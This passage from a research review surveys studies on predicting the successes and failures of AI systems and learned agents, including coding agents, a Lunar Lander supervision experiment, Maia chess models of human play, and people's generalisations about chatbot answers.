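An agent that writes software may take dozens of steps, and one early mistake can ruin the result. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory to such agents. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for its language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. It predicts a task's difficulty from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests that check the work and a correct solution.

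| What is new to the predictor | AUC | AUC of a simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of model and scaffold | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Tasks | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

For new combinations, the simple average is how often other agents solved the same task. In the other two rows, it is one past success rate used for every task. The results for new combinations are excellent, but both the model and the scaffold had appeared separately in training. The method can't make predictions for an entirely new language model until somebody has tested that model.

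The results for new tasks also slightly overstate how well failures can be predicted in real use, because a manager about to give an agent a job won't usually have a correct solution to show the predictor. When Ge and colleagues used only the problem statement, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79.

They also measured how many test results their prior replaced. Before a new combination had attempted any tasks, the estimate of its ability was off by 0.79 on average. For a task on which the true chance of success is 50%, an error of that size gives a prediction of 31% or 69%. An observer who started with almost no prior and picked tasks at random needed about ten results to do as well. By about 40 results, the prior no longer made a noticeable difference. A full run of the benchmark costs $350 to $500, so someone who only needs an estimate of overall ability could save a good deal of money by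 running 40 well-chosen tasks instead.

### Is the system unpredictable, or the predictor too weak?

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a given family can achieve. They illustrate this with six self-driving cars that perform equally well on average. One car does worse as roads become more winding, so a simple rule predicts its failures. Another car's failures follow no obvious pattern in the road or the fog, and a more complex predictor might or might not find one.

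Predictability is also different from quality. A program that always gives the wrong answer is perfectly predictable. A good program with rare failures that no one can anticipate may be harder to use safely than a weaker one that fails only on scanned contracts.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessors more likely did poorly on unfamiliar questions because they lacked information about those questions than because language models choose words with some randomness, which the researchers suggest may partly explain the results. They had set the models to a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all of this randomness, so most failures would probably have happened again on a second try. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly think their own assessors were limited by training questions that left many combinations of demands uncovered and included too few very hard items. They expect broader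 training data to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but this is a hypothesis.

The results for coding agents are similar. Ge and colleagues could predict a new combination's result with an AUC of about 0.93 when other agents had already attempted the task, but at most 0.84 when none had. The agents were equally random in both cases, so most of the difference must come from not knowing how hard the task is.

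A predictor can know which tasks are hard without knowing which attempts will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two abilities by also comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes equally many attempts at an easy task, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one, where it succeeds 10% of the time. A predictor that knows only which task is being attempted has an overall AUC of 0.90, but its AUC within each task is 0.5 because it gives every attempt at that task the same forecast.

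If nothing visible beforehand distinguishes one attempt from another, the agent's own randomness limits how accurately an observer can predict the outcome, however many test results the observer has. This was the case for the Lunar Lander pilot who sometimes acted at random. To predict better, the observer needs information that differs between attempts, such as the agent's first few steps.

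## Are learned policies harder to predict than human ones?

The start of an attempt often shows how it will end, but perhaps less often when the agent doesn't act as a person would. Kandul and colleagues tested this by showing people the beginnings of Lunar Lander flights, some by a trained program and some by a human pilot, and asking which would land. People predicted the program's results less accurately than the human pilot's, and they didn't notice the difference in their accuracy.

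### The Lunar Lander experiment

The participants, 119 university students, saw a few example landings and crashes, then flew 30 rounds themselves and saw how each one ended. On average, they landed only 10.5% of their flights, and most never landed.

They then watched recordings of 20 flights by the program and 20 by the human pilot. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the participant guessed whether the craft would land or crash. They got no feedback on their guesses. To encourage careful guesses, the researchers picked one flight from each set of 20 at random and paid 8 Swiss francs if the participant had guessed it correctly. Some participants knew whether the program or the human was flying, and others did not.

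| Correct predictions | Trained program | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landings, pilot named | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Crashes, pilot named | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| All flights, pilot named | About 59% | About 68% |
| Landings, pilot not named | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Crashes, pilot not named | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| All flights, pilot not named | About 58% | About 66% |

The figures for all flights are weighted averages of the rows for landings and crashes. With the program, participants did no better than if they had always guessed "landing", which would have been right 60% of the time. But none of them did that, and they had no way to learn from the experiment how often the recorded flights landed. Their own flights nearly always crashed. If they thought landings and crashes were equally likely, the fairer baseline is 50%, which they beat with both pilots.

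The recordings gave participants some information about how the program's flights would end. When they knew the pilot, they predicted a landing for 62% of the flights the program landed and 46% of those it crashed, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the human pilot, the figures were 70% and 34%, a gap of 36 points. These percentages also imply that participants' crash predictions were right about 59% of the time for the human pilot and 48% for the program. A supervisor who took over whenever a participant expected the program to crash would have interrupted slightly more landings than crashes.

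Before they learned their results, participants estimated how many of their guesses were right. Their average estimates were almost the same for both pilots, which was about right for the program and slightly too low for the human. Participants didn't realise that the program was harder to predict, though on average they weren't overconfident. A supervisor who doesn't realise this has no reason to watch the program more closely.

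Participants who landed more often were more confident but not clearly more accurate. For each extra 10 percentage points in their own landing rate, participants estimated their accuracy about 2 points higher, with no clear change in actual accuracy for either pilot. By the researchers' regression, someone who landed half their flights would expect to be right about 70% of the time, which is close to their predicted accuracy for the human pilot but about 11 points too high for the program. This doesn't show that training supervisors to fly would be useless, because the researchers didn't assign skill at random. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well an expert would predict, because most participants never landed.

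### Why the program was harder to predict

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the program's unfamiliar manoeuvres. When a person drifts away from the pad, something has probably gone wrong, but for this program, drifting out and sliding back was normal. An observer who judged it by human standards could easily expect a crash. Knowing that the pilot was a machine can't be the main reason for the gap, because it was about 10 points when participants knew who was flying and 8 when they didn't.

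The experiment doesn't rule out another possible explanation. The slide to the pad comes late in the flight, so a recording that stops halfway may contain less information about how the program's flight will end than about how a person's will. One could check this by training a separate predictor on thousands of similar recordings of each pilot. If it also did worse with the program, the difficulty would come partly from the flights themselves, and not just from people's unfamiliarity with them.

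The experiment also covers only one game and one kind of trained agent. The researchers chose recordings in which the program and the human pilot succeeded equally often, which makes the comparison fair but removes an advantage learned policies often have. Programs usually become good at Lunar Lander, and a pilot that nearly always lands is easy to predict.

The researchers also did not report how accuracy changed with the number of flights watched. Each participant saw 20 partial flights by the program but never learned how they ended, so the results don't show whether watching complete flights would have closed the gap, or how many it would have taken.

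The difficulty may be greater in more complicated settings. Kandul and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Anderson, Dodge and others as evidence that people are much worse at predicting AI behaviour in real-time strategy games than in image classification.

### How well programs predict human chess moves

The participants had a lifetime of experience with people and almost none with trained pilots. A program can gain experience with people from game records, such as those of billions of chess games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players at one skill level, from a rating of 1100 to 1900. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

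No version of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, or Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched more than 46% of human moves at any skill level tested. Maia's worst result was also 46%, which came when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Letting Maia search ahead for good moves made its predictions worse. An observer can therefore play chess far better than people and still predict their moves poorly.

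On a later test of 884,049 positions from fast games, the original Maia matched 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 matched 52.0%, and Maia-3 matched 57.1%. Part of Maia-3's improvement comes from using earlier positions from the current game. In a small version of the model, Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions, which contain only three or four of the player's own moves, raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Adding 31 gave no further benefit.

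*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a program that uses Maia-3's design but also receives both players' remaining time and how long their last few moves took. Under Maia-3's own test rules, it matched 57.9% of moves, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. Those rules leave out opening moves, faster games and time scrambles. When these were included, the program matched 56.8% and Maia-3 matched 55.5%, though Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because it had never trained on time scrambles.

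To isolate the effect of the clock, the researchers trained two smaller, nearly identical networks, only one of which received the clock as input. The clock improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall, and by 2.5 when the player had less than 5% of their starting time left. It also brought the network's blunder rate closer to that of people. In a set of positions where players were that short of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. When the researchers drew moves at random from the networks' predicted probabilities, the network with the clock blundered on 11.4% and the one without it on 9.5%. When they gave the first network false clock readings that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%.

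As with Kumar S's chess program, missing context explains some of the apparent randomness in human play. But this result concerns how often people blunder, and a program can get that rate right without predicting which moves will be blunders. Worse play can also be more predictable. Players made much worse moves when they had almost no time, yet the network with the clock matched 59.1% of those moves, compared with 54.8% when players had plenty of time. The positions also differed, so time pressure may not be the only reason for the gap.

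Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and average players is close to a ceiling of around 50%, because these players are inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for choosing a move are harder for a network to learn. Accordingly, larger networks improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

### How many games an individual model needs

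General Maia networks predict what a typical chess player of a given rating would do. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained one of these networks further on a single person's games.

| Games by the player | Nearest general model | Individual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
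| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the individual model was worse than the general one, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in those games. (The general model's scores vary because each row covers different players.) Few people could supply the 5,000 games the individual model needed. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing that many would take about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a large chess site, have done so.

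Their own program, Maia4All, is the method mentioned earlier that needs only about 20 games. It first trains on prototype players with long histories and represents each one by a short list of numbers. For a new player, it finds the prototypes whose play is most similar, averages their numbers and adjusts the result to fit the new player's moves. The rest of the network stays fixed, so a handful of games can distort much less of the model.

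With 20 games from a new player, Maia4All matched 53.2% of that player's moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2, the general model it started from. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first 20 games and the prototypes together. Training Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games, without prototypes, gained only 0.4 points.

The 20 games are only a small part of the data behind these predictions. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that each prototype requires around 2,500 games, and Tang and colleagues tested a version with 1,100 prototypes. Maia-2 itself had trained on 169 million games (*Maia-2*, 2024).

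*Matilda* reports an even smaller improvement for a program built on Maia-3. It measures the average penalty, −log p, per move, as in ToMnet's training. Fitting a new player's numbers from their first 10 moves made predictions slightly worse than treating them as a generic player. It took about 60 moves, or roughly two games, to break even, and 500 moves reduced the penalty by 0.94%. But starting from the average of similarly rated players reduced it by 0.81% before the program had seen any of the new player's moves. Most of what the program learned about a person from 500 moves was apparently common to people of similar strength.

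#### Recognising a player

Telling players apart takes less evidence than predicting them well. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran their individual models of 400 players on unlabelled games and picked the model that predicted the moves best. They identified the right player 98% of the time with 100 games and 86% with 10, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. Much of this accuracy depends on habitual openings, since accuracy with 10 games fell to 11% when they ignored each side's first 15 moves. Mistakes were just as revealing as good play, as they identified 98.9% of players using only the blunders in 100 games.

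This is the same problem as choosing among known candidate policies, where small differences add up over many observations. Suppose each model is right 50% of the time on other people's moves and 55% on its own player's, a relative advantage ε of 0.1. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that, with n players, the right model comes out ahead with probability at least 1 − δ after

(24 / ε²) × (log n + log(1/δ))

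moves. For 400 players and 90% confidence, that is about 20,000 moves, several times as many as 100 games contain. The bound guarantees success under simple assumptions, so it's not surprising that the method needed fewer moves in practice. Even near-perfect recognition left the models mispredicting over 40% of the moves.

### How well programs predict a learned player

Monroe and colleagues used the same type of network to predict people and to predict Leela, so their results are roughly comparable. A network with 4 million weights matched 58.5% of the moves that Leela favoured in games against itself, and a similar network with 5 million weights matched 55.4% of human moves. These results suggest that a learned player need not be especially hard to predict for an observer with plenty of its games to train on, even when it plays far better than any person. They don't show that Leela is easier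 to predict than people are, because the positions, the training data and the length of training all differed.

The researchers point out that nobody could score 100% on this test, because Leela's games against itself involve deliberate randomness and many positions have several good moves. None of these chess papers measures how many games an observer would need to predict a new learned player as well as Maia4All predicts a new person after 20 games.

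Very strong human players are an intermediate case. *Matilda* takes Maia-3's most likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate them and learns how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For people rated above 3000, this raised prediction accuracy in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. The test excluded accounts that belonged to engines or suspected cheats, which made up most of the raw records at that level. Extra training data without the engine's evaluations barely helped. In Go, similar evaluations improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. The improvement was about as large for professional games from 2014–15, before strong Go programs existed, so it doesn't depend on players having copied machines.

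If an agent usually finds the best move, an observer that can also find it can predict the agent well without having watched it before. Chess engines, which predict ordinary players poorly, are therefore useful for predicting the best ones. The benefit is limited to good moves, however, so an observer that relies on an agent's competence will be worst at predicting its mistakes. For players rated above 2800, *Matilda* cut the penalty by 34.5% when the player chose Stockfish's top move, but did 3.8% worse than Maia-3 when the player chose another move.

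### When people predict machines well

People can sometimes anticipate even the strange mistakes of a learned system. Adversarial images fool image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Some look like meaningless patterns to people, yet a classifier labels them as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with five sets of adversarial images and found that people could pick the classifier's label from relevant alternatives. This held even for images that others had described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

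This is evidence against the idea that learned systems are always alien to us. But the task was easier than supervising a classifier. People who choose between labels already know that the classifier's output was one of them, so they only have to pick the object that the image most resembles. They might still fail to foresee that a classifier would label the image as any object at all. The image also contains most of the evidence they need, whereas Lunar Lander participants had to work out how an unfamiliar pilot would respond to situations that hadn't arisen yet.

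A program can also be easier to predict than a person because it is more consistent. ROTE predicted scripted agents much better than it predicted people acting out the same scripts. A trained network can be just as consistent if it always takes its most probable action.

### Familiarity, regularity and human-likeness

The expected squared error of a prediction, given earlier, is the sum of (p − q)², which knowledge can reduce, and q(1 − q), which it can't. Regularity affects the second term. If an agent nearly always does the same thing in situations that look the same to the observer, q is close to 0 or 1, so the second term is small. Familiarity affects the first term, because an observer who knows similar agents starts with a p closer to q. Human-likeness reduces error only for observers whose experience comes from people, which includes nearly all human observers as well as programs such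 as Maia.

A program can be human-like without being regular, or the reverse. If Maia-3 always plays its most probable move, it is both human-like and perfectly regular, and anyone with a copy can predict every move. If it instead picks moves at random according to its probabilities, it is still human-like but about as erratic as the players it imitates. Leela with its randomness switched off would be regular but not human-like, so someone with a copy could predict it perfectly, while an average chess player would often have no idea what its next move would be.

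The Lunar Lander experiment changed familiarity and human-likeness together, and it didn't measure regularity. A follow-up could separate these factors by adding a program trained to fly like a person, and by starting each pilot many times from the same position to see how much its flights vary. It could also let some participants watch complete flights by the original program before predicting. If they then predicted the program as accurately as they predicted the human pilot, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause of the original gap. If the gap remained after they had watched hundreds of flights, the program would probably be less regular, or the first half of each flight would reveal less about how it ended.

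## What do people conclude from a few right and wrong answers by an AI?

Unlike participants in the Lunar Lander experiment, people who use a chatbot often find out whether it got something right, but only for a few questions. They have to decide which other questions to trust it with. An assessor could help, but most people rely on intuition.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this intuition with what they call the human generalization function,

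b(x | x′, f).

This is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question, x′. Comparing this probability with the person's belief before they saw that answer shows how much they learned from the answer.

To measure the function, the researchers showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. People then saw whether an unnamed model had answered another question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to keeping track of shuffled objects.

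For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT could also predict whether most people would revise their estimate for a new pair, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor that used only whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. By BERT's estimates, they are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A mistake in chemistry changes what they expect on a question about metabolism, but their expectations in arithmetic stay the same after a right answer about a television sitcom.

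People may be ignoring some useful evidence, since a general ability seems to affect a model's results on every task, as in Krumdick and colleagues' method. But one answer is weak evidence of that ability, so ignoring it is not a large mistake.

### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries the first model soon sees that it is only good for arithmetic, but a user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

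| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 30 | 90 |
| Right answers | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |

The second model is at least as good on every question, but a third of the answers its user receives are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, as it might in medicine, the weaker model is better for these users.

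To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them using BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, and setting α to 99 represents one who has to be 99% sure.

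With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst, 0.466. With α at 99, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, 0.379 to 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The final gap is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be partly chance. When α is 99, right answers hardly count, and the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. This doubt was a little under 40% for all eight models. GPT-4 may have scored lowest because it got more of the first questions right, which made people more confident about its other answers, including the wrong ones. The score also never applies the 99% threshold, although a user who insisted on being 99% sure wouldn't rely on a model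 for a question they were 60% sure about. The clearer result is that people had little idea which questions any of these models would get wrong.

People seem to be better at predicting whether the next answer will be right when the answers come from other people, although Vafa and colleagues tested this only on a small scale, with questions on high-school chemistry and logical deduction and human answers from 15 people. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, they were correct more often if a person had given it. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. As with the unnamed pilots in Lunar Lander, they couldn't have been reacting to a label, so the difference probably comes from the pattern of mistakes. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked one football player's position through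 a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

### Judging an AI by what people find difficult

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge AI systems with a model they normally use for other people. Like item response theory, this model gives each person or system a single level of ability. For example, a strong student might get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student might get 80% and 20%.

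| What the observer sees | What it does to the odds |
|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question | 1.2 to 1 in favour of the strong student |
| Right answer to a hard question | 3 to 1 in favour of the strong student |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 2 to 1 in favour of the weak student |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 10 to 1 in favour of the weak student |

One mistake on an easy question is therefore strong evidence of low ability, provided that "easy" means easy for the one answering. Dreyfuss and Raux think people instead use a mixture,

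perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

They call this human projection. At λ = 1, people assume that an AI finds the same things hard as they do.

#### The mathematics experiments

The researchers tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. The adults they recruited got 67% right on average, and a 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. How difficult people found a question had almost no relation to whether ChatGPT got it right. It got about a fifth of both the easy and the hard questions wrong.

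Other participants then predicted ChatGPT's results. Their average forecast of 80% was almost exactly right, but they didn't know which questions it would get wrong. They gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

A few observations wouldn't reveal this error. Suppose an observer can't decide whether ChatGPT gets 65% or 80% of the hardest questions right, and the truth is 80%. By the earlier formula for choosing between two candidates, the observer needs to see about 85 answers to such questions, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of 80%.

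Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and revised their forecast for a second question, which was always hard. Their confidence rose about 13 percentage points more after a right answer to a hard question than to an easy one. It fell about 5 points more after a wrong answer to an easy question than to a hard one. Both effects fit the theory, but the one for wrong answers is modest. When participants judged a person instead, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

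Seeing many answers corrected the belief for some people but not for everyone. In another experiment, 117 participants gave each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, and saw whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best plan was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would never settle on this plan, because they would assume that whoever is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants ended up choosing the best plan and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% chose the AI for everything. Participants saw results only from the solver they picked, so anyone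 who gave all the easy problems to the AI got little evidence that people were better at them.

#### A parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks its replies from a collection of answers that people have checked, and it sometimes picks the answer to a different question. The 905 participants, all parents or expectant parents, saw three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that a person who misunderstood the question might plausibly give, and the rest saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, but advice on brands of baby food is not. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

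Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes. Offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but those are only about 6 and 15 people.

Dreyfuss and Raux see this as an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But people can learn more about a chatbot from one useless answer than from another. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might also misunderstand more questions in future. The experiment measured only how people reacted to the mistakes, so it can't show whether this is true.

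#### A result that points the other way

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to rely less on an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones, but didn't find a clear difference. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

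Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by about 1 cent more than failures on complex ones, with a standard error of about 1 cent. The true difference could therefore be zero or about 3 cents, as much as the effect of two extra failures.

The setting may also have made projection less likely. The diagrams appeared in order of complexity, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if the pattern of failures is clear.

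### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Many questions, such as how much to give to a stranger, have no right answer, so an observer has to predict what an AI will choose rather than whether it will succeed. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make nine such decisions with tokens worth real money. The participants then predicted the average choice GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user.

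| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of getting back 3 times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

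In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For the third decision in the table, people expected GPT-4o to bet a little more than people do, but it bet far less.

Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their personal tastes. He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

A + ρ(own choice − A) + r(M − A),

where A is the average human choice and M is the AI's. A perfect observer would have r = 1 and ρ = 0. The estimates of r were between 0.08 and 0.20, and those of ρ were between 0.15 and 0.49. For giving away tokens, r was about 0.20 and ρ about 0.35, so someone who gave 47 tokens would predict about 27 + 7 + 4 = 38. People weren't just repeating their earlier answers, because generous people also predicted more generosity from GPT-4o in a decision they hadn't made themselves.

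A separate group of 300 people predicted what other people would choose. Their own choices influenced their predictions about as much as in the first group, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They were off by about 4 tokens when predicting how many others would give away, compared with 17 for the group predicting GPT-4o. Projecting your own tastes causes less error when you are predicting people, because the average human choice is then the right starting point.

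Participants saw none of GPT-4o's choices before they predicted, so these results describe their prior. One or two examples might have corrected much of that prior, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Do newer systems fail where people do?

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. If newer models' mistakes fall more often on questions that people find hard, projection becomes a reasonable way to predict these models. The evidence from 2026 is mixed and varies by subject and model.

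In mathematics, AI models do somewhat worse on questions that people find harder. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 18% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when models could reason at length, and 27% when they had to answer almost immediately. The figure was only 0.2% in Dreyfuss and Raux's test of ChatGPT, though averaging over many models removes noise that would weaken the relationship for a single model. It is therefore not foolish to start by expecting an AI to do worse on harder questions, even though this was wrong for that version of ChatGPT.

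But this is an average, and models differ widely. Park and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly the same score, in which one failed mostly on questions that students found hard and the other failed on easier ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 99.4%, or about two mistakes in 339 questions. Knowing which questions students find hard does little to help predict such an accurate model, because someone who always predicts a right answer will almost never be wrong.

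More reasoning may also weaken the relationship. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors to estimate a model's chance of solving a competition problem from its internal activity before it began to answer. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation between this estimate and how difficult the problems were for humans fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The predictors also became less accurate at higher effort, which could explain part of the fall.

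The length of a model's reasoning can also mislead an observer, because a long pause before an answer may mean only that people would find the question hard. Park and colleagues found that models wrote more on questions that more students got wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that length was more closely related to how hard the question was for people than to the model's own success.

In other subjects the results vary even more:

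- **Everyday cause and effect.** In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem led people and language models into similar mistakes.
- **Deliberately confusing computer code.** *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between people's accuracy and that of small reasoning models, but almost none for other small models.
- **Dutch word puzzles.** Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, according to *The Shared Word* (2026). But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong.
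- **French trivia.** In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On the topics they knew least about, models were close to guessing at every level.
- **Visual puzzles.** In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.

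Newer models may do better on the visual puzzles, since the best ones did well on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. But most of the mistakes on those questions still involved vision.

Other AI systems may be a better guide than people to what an AI will get right or wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on word puzzles. The models missed some words, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.457, higher than the correlation between any model's results and people's, but the two comparisons used different measures.

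### When a model of human ability saves observations

Suppose a user wants to rely on an AI for 20 kinds of task and needs to rule out a failure rate above 10% on each. This takes 29 successes in a row for one kind, so testing all 20 separately takes 580. If the AI finds the same kinds hard as people do, the user can run 29 tests on the kind people find hardest and assume that the AI does at least as well on the rest. If the AI finds different kinds hard, those 29 tests provide little evidence about the other 19 kinds.

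A quick check is to add one test of each of the other 19 kinds. If the AI fails half the time on three of those kinds, there is an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the AI has just passed 29 of the hardest tests, such a failure suggests that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how well this AI will do on it, rather than low ability, which it might suggest in a student. The user then needs to test each kind of task separately.

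## How fast do people's predictions of a machine improve with experience?

In most of the experiments on right and wrong answers, people saw only a few answers before predicting the next one, whereas regular users of an AI system see hundreds. To find out how much this experience helps, researchers have to follow the same people over many rounds and show them what the machine did in each one.

### Patterns people learn and patterns they miss

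In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), 218 students each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds and otherwise picked one of the other two moves at random. The students knew their opponent would stay the same, but not that it was a program. After every round they saw both moves and the result. They could win consistently only by predicting the program's next move, so their win rate is a good measure of how well they predicted it. A student who guessed would win about a third of the rounds, and one who knew the rule could win about 90%.

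| What the rule depends on | Programs | Students' win rate | When they started to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's last move | 4 | 58% to 67% | Early on |
| Result of the last round | 2 | 40% and 41% | Last 100 rounds |
| Result of the last round and the program's last change of move | 1 | 34% | Never |

One of the four simple programs usually played the move that would beat its own last one, so it cycled from rock to paper to scissors. One of the two programs in the middle row repeated its move after a win. After a loss it switched to the move that would beat its last one, and after a tie it switched to the move that would lose to its last one. Even in the last 100 rounds, students reliably beat both middle-row programs only after ties, so they had learned about a third of the rule.

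Individual win rates against the simple programs varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 17 percentage points, when luck alone would produce about 3 over 300 rounds. Some students must have found the rule quickly while others hardly used it. Against the most complex program, the standard deviation was only about 4 points, so probably almost nobody learned much of its rule.

The students had 300 rounds, which was plenty of evidence, but they didn't know what to look for. An observer who knows that a program's choice depends on the last result, but not how, would usually need only about a dozen rounds to learn all three parts of the rule. If the program makes the same kind of switch after each of two losses, the observer can be 99% sure of that part, because each switch is 18 times as likely under the right rule as under a wrong one. The students also played fast, averaging little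 more than two seconds a round, and received course credit however well they did, so more motivated people might learn more.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, had a language-model agent play the same seven programs to find out what limits people's predictions. The agent wrote guesses about its opponent's rule in plain English, checked them against later moves and acted on the best one. Like the students, it did well against most of the simple programs and poorly against the complex ones. When the researchers gave it a description of the true rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. It did nearly as well when given all seven rules without being told which was right. The agent could therefore test and apply most of the rules but couldn't come up with them itself. It still struggled with the most complex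 rule after reading the 352-word description.

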